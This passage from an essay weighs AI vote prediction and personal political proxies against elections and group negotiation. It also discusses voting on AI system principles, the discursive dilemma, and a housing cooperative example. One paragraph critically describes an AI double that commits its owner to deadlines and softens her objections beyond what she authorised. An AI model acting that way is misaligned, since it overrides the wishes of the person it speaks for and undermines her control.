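Predicting votes one person at a time also leaves out the groups through which most people take part in politics. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey described a public as people who are affected by others' actions, recognise this, and organise to do something about it. Members of such a group work out what they want partly by acting together. Parties, unions and churches can organise people in this way for years, which gives their leaders a reason to keep bargains.

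David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes one such group, which formed around the software that allocates kidneys from dead donors in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but had to include patients and donors' families. An early proposal relied heavily on how many extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant, and critics objected that this was unfair to older patients. Agreeing on a formula took about ten years. Almost no one got exactly what they wanted, but most of those involved could accept the result.

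A perfect predictor might have produced the same formula in the first year, but the patients and doctors would then have faced the next dispute with no experience of negotiating with each other. The cooperative's 40 would have little reason to form a residents' association if software settled each question overnight. With an association, they can look for allies, learn which neighbours keep their word, and return next year with a better proposal.

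Groups can also damage a democracy. The political scientist Sheri Berman has argued that the Nazis recruited through Weimar Germany's many clubs and associations. Ten years is also a long time to wait for a kidney. These are reasons to improve how groups form and deal with one another, but replacing votes with predictions would remove much of the groups' purpose, whether good or bad.

### The case for political proxies

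The comparison so far has been between a perfect machine and a fairly good election, but many elections are not good. Lechterman describes a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

One of the best-known proposals comes from the physicist César Hidalgo. As Lechterman describes it, each citizen would train a personal software agent on her views, and the agents would negotiate to draft and pass laws. On this view, societies elect politicians only because millions of people can't meet and vote on everything. If software removes that obstacle, laws could reflect everyone's opinions in detail, instead of those of whoever the majority elected.

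Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a more cautious case in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They argue that a ballot carries little information. A few big issues decide an election, and the winner claims a mandate for everything else. In a referendum, a popular idea can fail because the wording is slightly wrong, and its supporters may wait years to try again. A proxy that understood a voter's views could help her respond to hundreds of detailed questions, and ask her whenever it was unsure.

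They also point out that elections leave many people badly represented. Poorer people often vote less, some legislatures give certain areas more seats than their population justifies, and gerrymandering can leave a group outvoted in every district.

Low turnout is a serious problem for anyone who defends elections by their results. Suppose 55 members of a cooperative want handrails and 45 want a playground, but only 40% of the first group can get to an evening meeting, compared with 60% of the second. The playground wins by 27 votes to 22. Proxies for all 100 members would have chosen the handrails. Their prediction would differ from the vote but better reflect what the members want. The cooperative could also fix much of the turnout problem with postal ballots, which would let the absent members vote for themselves.

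A personal proxy also avoids some of the objections to Multivac. Its owner chooses to use it, can give it instructions and can dismiss it at any time, so she has more control over it than over her member of parliament. She keeps her influence if she can still overrule it before the count.

A proxy can cause problems even when its owner trusts it. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a team leader whose AI double attends meetings for her. It agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated plainly. She gave it permission to speak for her in general, but not to say these particular things. A political proxy could make the same mistake by trading away something its owner cares about to win something else. Few users of the debating site Habermolt ever corrected what their agents had written, so the right to overrule a proxy may not protect people much in practice.

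If many people use the same company's proxy, a bias in it could also push their votes in the same direction. Schneier and Sanders worry about this and about hacking. Their deepest concern is that people could lose the ability to govern themselves. If a machine often tells someone what she believes, she may come to believe it, and convictions need discussion and practice. Schneier and Sanders hope AI will help people take part more, but don't claim to know whether it will.

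Lechterman raises a different doubt, about whether frequent direct votes would produce good laws. Experienced politicians know how to negotiate, whom to ask for advice and how to judge a compromise. A proxy that accurately reported its owner's opinions on 300 bills would include many she had never thought through. This is a reason to be careful about how many questions go to a vote, whether people or their proxies cast the ballots.

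The case for prediction seems strongest for groups that have no vote to lose. The AI Frontiers extract suggests that AI could represent children, animals and future generations when people draft laws. But the AI's designers would have even more freedom to decide what those groups want, because a future generation can't object.

### Voting on how the system decides

An intermediate position is to have people vote on the system's principles or design and let the system make the individual decisions. Legislatures and officials already divide their work in roughly this way. The cooperative's members wouldn't have to meet about every radiator, and a resident who had to wait could look up the rule that put her neighbour first.

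Gabriel considers three ways to choose an AI system's principles fairly. The first is to find principles that people with different moral views already share, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. Only the third gives people influence over the result, since the other two can be done without asking anyone.

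Bachmann and colleagues describe in more detail what people could vote on. Voters could first decide whether to allow a system for a particular purpose at all. If the answer depends on how well it performs, they could choose the measures and the minimum scores in advance, setting each minimum at the median of voters' proposals so that extreme demands have little effect. They might need a second vote once the system is finished, because people can disagree about whether it has passed. Since companies often adapt a system for new purposes, each purpose would need its own approval. Voters could also choose the system's data sources and the principles it follows.

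All this would give people considerable control, but experts could still take much of it back. Bachmann and colleagues note that developers can easily dismiss public opinion by saying that the task requires a certain design. Their proposal also does not specify exactly who should vote.

Voting on principles can also produce decisions that a majority opposes. Suppose three members of the cooperative's repair committee vote separately on whether the lift is unsafe and whether unsafe equipment should come first in the budget.

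| Member | The lift is unsafe | Unsafe equipment comes first | The lift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The software applies the two statements that won and pays for the lift, although two of the three members oppose it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The committee could defend the result by citing the principle it had adopted, but the members would probably want to know about the conflict before the money was spent.

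The hardest cases are those nobody had in mind when they voted. Suppose the members are thinking about boilers when they adopt the principle that repairs affecting the most residents come first. The following winter, a washing machine that 80 people use breaks down in the same week as the lift, which only six people depend on. Under the principle, the money goes to the washing machine, even though the six can't leave the building without the lift.

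The software could follow the principle as written, which probably isn't what the members meant. It could predict what they would have said if they had thought of the lift, but then a predicted vote would still decide the matter, in the kind of case where there is least evidence for the prediction. It could also ask them, but Bachmann and colleagues consider complex collective decisions impractical while a system is running, which is why they want people to settle principles beforehand.

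This problem is more serious when a decision can't wait. The cooperative's software could detect the conflict, pay for a temporary lift repair and put the question to the members within a week. Their answer could then become part of the rule. When a self-driving car's brakes fail, there is no time to consult voters, so they could only review its choice afterwards and change the principle for future accidents.
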